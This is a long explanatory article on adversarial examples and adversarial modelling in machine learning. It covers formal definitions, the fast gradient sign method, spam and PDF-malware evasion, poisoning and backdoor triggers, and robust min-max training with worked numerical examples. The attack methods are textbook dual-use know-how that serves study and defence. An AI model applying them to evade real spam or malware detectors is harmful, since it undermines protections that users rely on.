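# Adversarial examples and adversarial modelling in statistical learning

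## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output. The standard illustration is a photograph, such as the stop sign in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018). The paper shows two pictures of the sign that look identical to a person, but a neural network labels the altered copy a yield sign because the researchers added a small, exact pattern to its pixels. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and video classifiers.

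Analysts usually judge a model by its average performance on typical inputs, but an opponent has no reason to supply typical inputs. In adversarial modelling, the analyst therefore specifies what the opponent wants, knows and is allowed to change, and judges the model by its loss against that opponent.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For a grey-scale image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, commonly from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Nobody can write by hand the rule that turns such a list into "stop sign". Developers instead choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples that people have labelled. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from neural networks, whose parameters are mainly the weights between successive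 layers of simple arithmetic units.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and that measure is the loss. Many classifiers produce a probability for every class and answer with the largest. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class: 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. If L(θ, x, y) stands for the loss on an input x with correct label y, training searches for parameters that make the average over n examples small:

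(1/n) · [L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₙ, yₙ)]

The examples are only a sample, but the developer cares about the expected loss on new inputs, which statisticians call the risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the classical setting as a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), a loss, and a class of candidate functions. The classical question is how large the sample must be before minimising the average loss on it yields nearly the best function in the class.

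The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that may change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Training moves each parameter a little way against its slope. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the slopes of the same loss with respect to the input, one per pixel. Moving each pixel a little in the direction of its slope raises the loss.

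A two-pixel image, x = (0.5, 0.5), illustrates this. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. Here s = 0.5, so it answers A, which we assume is correct. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient with respect to the input is (−1.13, 0.76), so darkening pixel 1 or brightening pixel 2 raises the loss. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.12 in these directions, the image becomes (0.38, 0.62), the score falls to −0.10, and the answer changes to B. The gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.19, −0.19), which is used for training and does not show which pixel to change.

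Average loss is a sensible target only if new inputs resemble the old ones. The standard assumption is that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that innocent changes break this assumption. For example, a model trained on pictures from one camera may do worse on pictures from another. An adversary breaks it in a more damaging way. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the process generating the data is independent of the analyst's activity. Some methods allow the data to drift over time, but they don't allow the drift to depend on the classifier. A spammer causes this kind of drift by studying the filter and changing messages to evade it.

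Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. High clean accuracy is weak evidence that a model resists adversarial examples, because it measures how often the model misclassifies randomly drawn inputs. It doesn't measure how close the nearest misclassified input is to a typical input, which is all that matters to an attacker who can search for mistakes.

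### The formal definition

Take an input x with correct label y, and a classifier f that gets it right, so that f(x) = y. Fix a perturbation set Δ, meaning all the changes the opponent may make. An adversarial example is then any point x + δ, with δ in Δ, for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. The condition f(x) = y keeps ordinary mistakes out. In work on images the set usually contains every perturbation up to a budget ε that leaves each of the m pixel values within its legal range:

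Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ}

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation, and two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a four-pixel image, the perturbation (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02) has ℓ∞ norm 0.02 and ℓ2 norm 0.04. The perturbation (0.04, 0, 0, 0) also has ℓ2 norm 0.04, but its ℓ∞ norm is twice as large. This gap can be much wider in images with more pixels. In a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, a shift of 0.01 in every pixel has the same ℓ2 norm as a shift of 0.28 in one pixel, but the ℓ∞ norms differ by a factor of 28. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm it refers to.

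Other norms suit other attacks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) note that limiting the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm normally produces a faint blur over the whole picture. Limiting the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, tends to produce a few strongly altered pixels that look like grains of salt and pepper.

All these norms stand in for the requirement that the change preserve the true class, which is hard to write down. If a vandal paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a model that classifies it as "yield" has made no mistake. An altered malware file must still run and do its damage, regardless of its appearance, and an altered spam message must still sell something. The set of allowed perturbations therefore depends on the application, and image research uses the ℓ∞ ball for convenience.

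Attacks also differ in which wrong answers count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "yield". Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples. Their terms are clearer, but most researchers did not adopt them.

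The definition that launched the deep-learning literature was targeted and set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a target label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r, by ℓ2 norm, for which f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays in range. They found that r was tiny, but their definition did not require it to be. Biggio and Roli complain that many readers nonetheless came to believe that an adversarial example has to be minimal. The smallest successful perturbation is a fair measure of a model's sensitivity. However, an attacker who can perturb the image by up to a fixed amount has no reason to use less, and will choose whichever permitted change makes the model most confident in the wrong answer.

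### Which comparison makes it an error?

"The model gets x + δ wrong" is ambiguous. Let x′ be the altered input and c the function that gives every input its true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of error in use. Some papers count an error when the model's prediction for x′ differs from its prediction for x, others when it differs from the original input's label, c(x), and others when it differs from the altered input's own true label, c(x′).

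The three definitions agree if the model is right on the original input and no permitted change alters the true class. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the second condition when they remarked that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows. That condition is hard to dispute for small changes to photographs, but it can fail completely for other kinds of data or larger changes.

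*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses parity functions to show that a small change to an input can change its true label. Suppose the input is a string of bits, and its label is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1011 has label 1, but flipping its last bit gives 1010, which has label 0. A perfect classifier therefore gives different answers for the two strings, and both are correct.

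| Name of the definition | x′ counts as an error when | Flawless parity classifier, one bit flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Error |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Error |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No error |

Flipping one bit reverses the label of any string, so a classifier that makes no errors has an adversarial risk of 100% under the corrupted-instance definition and zero under the error-region definition.

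The disagreement can also go the other way, so that a poor classifier looks robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists two bits, and the learned rule lists those two plus eighteen irrelevant ones. In a random string, about ten of the twenty listed bits are 0, and an attacker must switch all of them to 1 to change the learned rule's answer. By the prediction-change definition, the attacker therefore needs ten flips on average. But to cause a mistake, the attacker only has to make sure the two relevant bits are 1, which takes one flip on average because each is already 1 half the time. The true label is then 1, while the learned rule almost always still answers 0.

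Both groups conclude that the error-region definition is the right one in principle, and the parity case strongly supports that conclusion. However, the definition is hard to apply in measurements. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that true labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable, and uses the original label instead. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, also uses the original label. This substitution is sound as long as the perturbation budget is too small to change what the picture shows, but with a larger budget it starts to penalise correct behaviour.

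### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were making adversarial examples before the term existed. Early statistical spam filters weighed the words in a message. Dalvi and colleagues, who treated spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary, describe how senders learned to insert innocent words and break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, examined padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli recount that a spammer facing a linear filter can simply change the words with the largest weights first, so that few changes are necessary and the message stays readable. Before 2010, researchers had also proposed spreading the weight more evenly over the words, so that the spammer had to alter more of them.

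Nonlinear classifiers, which have curved decision boundaries, can be evaded, although for a while there was hope that they would resist. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the model's complicated transformation of its inputs was protecting it. Biggio and Roli explain that this was wrong because the attack suited linear classifiers, and nobody had yet tried one that suited the nonlinear model. Biggio's group then followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier's score and evaded both support vector machines (a standard family of classifiers) and neural networks, on PDF malware and handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to defeat nonlinear PDF detectors of the type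 they had thought robust.

Szegedy and colleagues reached much the same result in the same year while studying what the units inside a deep network represent, rather than security. They searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they had expected to see visible alterations to the objects or the background. The changed images instead looked like the original photographs. In one example, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classifies a range of pictures correctly but labels them all "ostrich" after changes that a viewer can hardly detect. Their paper named these inputs "adversarial examples", and many researchers took up the subject after it.

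Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from 2014, when that work appeared at a conference. They cite the spam papers of 2004, a broad classification of attacks on machine learning from 2006, and a dedicated workshop in 2007. They add that later work on deep networks rediscovered published methods, including iterative attacks with projected gradients and attacks that use a substitute model. Biggio and Roli are not neutral, since they wrote a good part of the neglected literature themselves, but they are plainly right about the dates. Gourdeau and colleagues also say that the spam work came first, and they credit Biggio's group with finding the effect independently. The 2013 work made a narrower but still considerable contribution by showing that the best image classifiers available could fail on changes invisible to people, which nobody had expected, whereas the extra words in a doctored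 spam message are visible to a reader.

### Evasion and poisoning

Everything so far concerns a model that has already been trained. Security researchers call an attack on such a model evasion, and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training itself. A spammer might use evasion by adding innocent words to a message to get it past the current filter, or poisoning by sending messages in the hope that the filter's owner will train on them and end up with a worse filter.

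The reference vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025). Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that causes a model to misclassify or misbehave at deployment time. The definition doesn't require the modification to be small, although the main text adds that such samples are similar to the originals, for instance by some distance measure. NIST follows common usage among machine-learning researchers in calling an attack "targeted" when the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts, and "untargeted" otherwise.

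The taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It lists evasion under predictive systems and puts attacks that work through the text given to a chatbot under separate headings. Within predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants to do: make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. Evasion happens at deployment and aims to produce wrong outputs. Poisoning happens during training and can either make the system useless to everyone or plant particular errors. To poison a system, the attacker may insert or modify training samples, or tamper with the model's parameters directly.

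The NIST report is less reliable on history. It traces early evasion attacks to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as well as to the 2004 work on spam. Kearns and Li studied learning from training examples corrupted by an adversary, which is poisoning, not evasion, by NIST's own definitions.

Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model associates some pattern, such as a small white square, with a class of the attacker's choosing. The model behaves normally until the attacker puts the same pattern on an input after deployment. Biggio and Roli reproduce a case in which a model classifies a stop sign carrying such a pattern as a speed-limit sign. The altered sign resembles an adversarial example, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker created. The adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast,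 worked on networks trained in the ordinary way on ordinary data.

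## How can a change too small to see alter a prediction?

Szegedy and colleagues discovered that ordinary networks can misclassify images after changes too small to see. They speculated that the wrong answers lie in tiny "pockets" scattered through the space of images, which random tests almost never hit even though nearly every image is close to one. The usual explanation for these pockets was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that nonlinearity is unnecessary, because even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough terms.

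### Many small changes add up

With n features instead of two pixels, the linear classifier's score is s = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and a positive score still means "A". Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image. Suppose x is an A, so the opponent wants to lower the score, and can change each feature by at most ε.

The sum w·δ has one term per feature, and the opponent can choose each term separately. The lowest possible value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the opponent gets by lowering the feature by ε if its weight is positive and raising it by ε if its weight is negative. The worst perturbation is therefore −ε·sign(w), and it lowers the score by

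ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average size m, this equals εmn. The effect grows with the number of features n, although no single feature moves by more than ε.

If an image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ = 100. With a score of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the worst change lowers the score by 1.0, to −0.5, and the answer flips to B. Each pixel contributes only 0.0001 to the fall.

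The smallest budget that flips the prediction is |s|/‖w‖₁, which here is 0.005. An 8-bit image file records brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the opponent needs little more than one step per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the file has already discarded any difference smaller than a step, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. A linear classifier still does, in proportion to its weights.

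### Worst-case change and random change

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01. Each pixel still shifts the score by 0.0001, but about half the shifts are upward and half downward, so they nearly cancel. The variance of the total shift is 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001, so its standard deviation is 0.01. A typical random change therefore moves the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the opponent achieves with pixel changes of the same size. The total shift would have to be 50 standard deviations from its mean to flip the answer.

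The factor of 100 is √n. In general, random signs move the score by about ε‖w‖₂, while the worst signs move it by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √n when all the weights have the same size and smaller when a few weights dominate. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the factor is √n for every linear classifier. A perturbation of length r pointing along w moves the score by r‖w‖₂, while a random one of the same length typically moves it by r‖w‖₂/√n.

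*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established this gap for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*, with bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi covered other kinds of noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), including sparse noise and the rounding errors of digital storage.

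Szegedy and colleagues had already measured the gap on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One of their small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, made no mistakes on its training images. They then altered those images in different ways. "Size" here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.

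| Change to the training images | Size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.058 on average | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% |

On training images, noise nearly twice as large as the adversarial perturbation did not reduce the network's accuracy. Networks tend to do better on images they were trained on, but noise also had little effect on similar networks given test images, where noise of size 0.1 raised the error only from about 2% to between 2.6% and 2.8%. In another demonstration, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still correct.

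The √n rule is only a rough guide to these figures. For 784 pixels √n is 28, so a linear two-class model that fails at an adversarial distortion of 0.058 should withstand noise up to a size of about 1.6 on most images. The network began to make mistakes well before that, because it had ten classes rather than two and because some images lie much closer to a boundary than the average distortion suggests. The gap between the adversarial distortion and the noise the network could withstand was still very large, which explains why nobody had noticed the problem by testing networks on noisy pictures.

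For the same reason, training on noisy images does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of test images under worst-case perturbations of the same size, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. When the noise was drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε, the figure was 90.4%.

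### From a weighted sum to a network

A deep network has no single list of weights, but over a short enough distance any smooth function is close to a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The second term is again a weighted sum, with g in place of w. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker picks δ = ε·sign(g), which under the approximation raises it by ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because it needs only one gradient, which the attacker can compute with the same procedure that training uses. If the result must be a valid image, the attacker also clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

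The attack on the two-pixel image earlier was an FGSM step with ε = 0.12. The gradient was (−1.13, 0.76), so the predicted rise in the loss is 0.12 × (1.13 + 0.76) ≈ 0.23. The actual rise was 0.27, because the loss curves upward even when the score is linear. This curvature doesn't change which direction is best, because the loss rises whenever the score of the correct class falls. The change that lowers the score most therefore also raises the loss most, so FGSM finds the true worst case for a linear classifier with two classes.

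Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact in an experiment on logistic regression, a standard method that turns a linear score into a probability. They trained a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The attack uses only one pattern, the signs of the weights, which it adds to every digit of one class and subtracts from every digit of the other.

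A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defend allowing a change this large by arguing that MNIST pixels mostly record "ink" or "no ink", and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This reasonably supports the claim that the digits keep their true class, but the experiment is not evidence about invisible changes.

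"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a well-known picture of a panda beside a copy with changes too small to see, which GoogLeNet, a leading image network at the time, puts in a different class. The size of the change to each pixel value, ε, was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network rescales pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, contains 150,528 numbers, so the effects of even such small changes can add up.

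The method also worked on whole test sets, not just on one picture. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of images when the task was to recognize all ten digits. It fooled a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, on 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that modern networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. The team also tried a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. However,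 such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train similar but deeper models resulted in high error on the training set.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later confirmed that the mechanism does not depend on anything a network has learned. It proves that a gradient step of this type finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. Why training preserves or worsens this sensitivity is a separate problem.

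### Do more pixels make it worse?

The expression εmn suggests that high-resolution images should be much easier to attack than small ones. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the score grows in proportion to εmn.

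They checked this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and adding a little noise. A linear classifier misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits required a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images have over 50 times as many pixels.

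They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. With 5,000 equal weights and a threshold midway between the classes, an attacker has to change each of those pixels by 0.5 to reach the boundary, which turns the right half visibly grey.

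The flipping budget |s|/‖w‖₁ shows why both examples are correct. An image is easy to attack when its score is small compared with the sum of the absolute weights. In the half-black, half-white images, every relevant pixel supports the correct answer, so the score is large. In the 10,000-pixel example, the evidence nearly cancels, so the score is only 0.5 while the absolute weights add up to 100. Having many features makes this near-cancellation possible but does not guarantee it.

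Weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows with √n rather than n. The worked example follows the same rule if its weights have size 1/√n. With 40,000 pixels and weights of 0.005, the worst change at ε = 0.01 moves the score by 2.0, twice as much as before, while a random change still moves it by about 0.01.

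Enlarged digits contain no new detail, so they are a poor substitute for real high-resolution photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank three collections of large images (vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and pictures made by ten image generators) to sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They trained sixteen models for every collection and size, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel that a multi-step attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images.

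When the number of pixels rose 39-fold, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones. These results lie between two predictions. The fall would have been 39-fold if the Euclidean length of the necessary change had stayed the same, and Tanay and Griffin's argument implies no fall at all. More pixels did make these classifiers easier to fool, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

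### How far does the straight line hold?

FGSM uses the slope at the original image for the whole step, which is accurate when the step is very small. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used this approximation to predict the smallest ε that would fool a network on each MNIST test image. They divided the gap between the two highest class scores by the rate at which the perturbation closes it. The prediction matched the true value closely when that value was small, and less well when it was larger.

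On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cubuk and colleagues found that an ε of 0.2 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale lowered the accuracy of every network they studied by 10 to 25 percentage points. That ε is a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. They attribute the drop more to the gap than to the slope, because a network's two best guesses are almost tied on many images.

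The linear approximation is much worse over the distances that attacks normally cover. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a great many regions, and its slope changes where one region meets the next. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the approximation with an algorithm they developed to find every such change along a line between two images. They applied it to the line from a test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified.

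If the network were linear over the whole FGSM step, the line would stay inside one region, but it crossed many. It also typically crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinarily trained networks on one set of images, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the cases ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The network is therefore typically less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, although in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random line.

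Counting linear regions could mislead, since the gradient might barely change from one to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the explanation requires only a roughly constant gradient, not exact linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, and found an average difference of over 250%. The tangent at the original image is thus a poor description of the network over the full step. A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, because the attack succeeds as long as the loss keeps rising along one line, however much the rest of the gradient changes.

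Results from larger steps agree with the measurement. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produces an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for any ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the model were linear, raising ε sixteenfold would push far more images over the boundary. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one also do better than FGSM. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rightly counts this against the linear explanation, since no attack could improve on FGSM if the loss were linear throughout the allowed range.

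The explanation that networks are "too linear" has the least support. If it were correct, networks that resist attack should be less linear than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear regions along the same distance.

The additive mechanism still holds despite all of this. Coordinated changes to thousands of inputs add up where random changes cancel, and the gradient at the original image is usually good enough to show how to coordinate them, even if the slope soon changes. Goodfellow and colleagues were also right that adversarial examples are not confined to isolated pockets. When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction, the model misclassified it over a long, unbroken stretch.

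In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) later measured this in many directions. Around each of 100 test photographs, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it usually stayed short in the directions between them too. The boundary curved more within these adversarial directions than within random ones, consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's result. Because so many directions lead to a nearby error, an attacker can succeed with a crude estimate of the best one.

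## What does it mean to model an adversary in statistical learning?

FGSM and the other attacks described so far start from a trained model. A developer who expects an attack can plan for it earlier, while choosing the model. To do so, the developer must include the opponent in the objective that training minimizes.

### Average risk and adversarial risk

Ordinary training aims at a low average risk, E[L(θ, x, y)], where E stands for the expected value over new inputs x and their labels y. Now suppose an opponent sees the model and each input, and then picks the most damaging perturbation in the set Δ. The expected loss becomes the adversarial risk:

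E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The adversarial risk is still an expectation over ordinary inputs, but it uses the highest loss that a permitted perturbation of each input can cause. If Δ contains only the zero perturbation, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk, and enlarging Δ can raise the adversarial risk but never lower it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which the opponent can cause an error, which equals one minus the robust accuracy.

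Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the minimisation of this quantity the central problem of the field:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula contains two nested tasks. The inner task is the attacker's, which is to find the perturbation that gives a fixed model the highest loss. The outer task is training, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even under such perturbations. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner task. For large networks nobody can solve either task exactly, so developers use approximate attacks for the inner task and gradient steps for the outer one.

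Mądry and colleagues argue that the formula's main advantage is its guarantee. Earlier defences typically targeted particular attacks, whereas a low adversarial risk means that, on most inputs, no attack within Δ can succeed. When a classifier answers wrongly, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the logarithmic loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the adversarial risk is 0.069, the opponent can therefore cause errors on at most 10% of inputs. This guarantee holds only if the risk is calculated from the true maximum, because an attack that misses the worst perturbation gives a figure that is too low.

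Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald and to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that stay acceptable for every possible value of the uncertain data. In the 1940s Wald proposed judging a statistical procedure by its largest expected loss over all possible states of the world. He placed the maximum outside the expectation because a single state holds for the whole problem, whereas the adversarial risk has it inside because the opponent chooses a new change for every input. Suppose a classifier gets one image wrong only if the opponent brightens it, and another only if the opponent darkens it. An opponent who must apply the same change to both images can cause only one error, but an opponent who chooses separately for each can cause both.

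### What the modeller must state

The formula is only as good as its description of the opponent. Biggio and Roli divide that description, called the threat model, into what the opponent wants, knows and can do.

| | What to state | A spammer, for example | In the min-max formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which errors the opponent wants, and on which inputs | Wants spam delivered, and has no interest in legitimate mail | Wants the highest loss on every input |
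| Knowledge | What the opponent knows of the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters | Knows which words filters look for, but not their weights | Knows everything, including θ |
| Capability | Whether the opponent can touch the training data, and which changes are possible | Can add words, but must keep the sales pitch | Can apply any δ in Δ after training |

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all four items in the table. In what Biggio and Roli call a grey-box attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker can then collect similar data, train a substitute model and attack that instead. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli label this setting "zero-knowledge" but dispute that such attackers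 know nothing about the system. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what its training images showed. Attackers need some knowledge of the features. For instance, inserting code that never runs will not change the verdict of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs.

Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, say that real attackers almost never have white-box access, except perhaps insiders. Assuming white-box access is still useful, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage than the best attacker who knows everything. Similarly, an attacker who wants a stop sign read as "yield" may choose a different δ from one who wants any error at all, but neither can push the loss above the maximum over Δ.

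A threat model can also limit the opponent's computing power. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which protects messages only against opponents with a realistic amount of computing time. They propose similarly limiting opponents in machine learning to using only gradients of the loss.

### Linear regression with a worst-case opponent

In linear regression the inner task has an exact solution. The model predicts a number y as x·β, where β is a list of coefficients, and the usual loss is the squared residual, where the residual is r = y − x·β. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by δ·β, so the residual becomes r − δ·β.

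Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the opponent can move the prediction up or down by at most ε‖β‖₁, for the same reason as with the linear classifier: every feature moves by ε in whichever direction its coefficient makes harmful. The opponent pushes the prediction further away from y, so the absolute residual grows from |r| to |r| + ε‖β‖₁. The worst squared loss is therefore

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)²

With β = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = 1.5, the prediction is 1, so the residual is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If ε = 0.1, the opponent lowers the first feature to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1. The prediction falls to 0.7, the residual grows to 0.8, and the loss rises to 0.64. The formula gives the same result, since ‖β‖₁ = 3 and (0.5 + 0.1 × 3)² = 0.64.

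A second model, with β = (0.9, 0), predicts 0.9 for the same input. Its ordinary loss is 0.36, worse than the first model's 0.25, but its worst-case loss is (0.6 + 0.09)² ≈ 0.48, better than the first model's 0.64. Someone expecting this opponent would therefore choose the second model, even though minimising the ordinary loss favours the first. The second model does better in the worst case because its coefficients are smaller, so the opponent can change its prediction less.

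*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) gives the general form of the rule. If the budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, ‖β‖₂ replaces ‖β‖₁, and each of the other ℓp norms likewise has a corresponding norm of β. In the example, ‖β‖₂ is 2.24, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 raises the loss only to 0.52. The worst-case loss is convex in β, so it has no false minima where training could get stuck. The outer task is therefore also easy for linear regression.

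### How worst-case fitting compares with the lasso and ridge regression

Statisticians penalised large coefficients long before researchers studied adversarial examples. The lasso and ridge regression both minimise the average squared residual plus a penalty, which is λ‖β‖₁ for the lasso and λ‖β‖₂² for ridge regression, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Both are forms of regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit to the training data in the hope of better predictions on new data. The lasso tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge regression shrinks all of them, usually without setting any to zero.

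Multiplying out the worst-case loss shows the family resemblance:

r² + 2ε|r|‖β‖₁ + ε²‖β‖₁²

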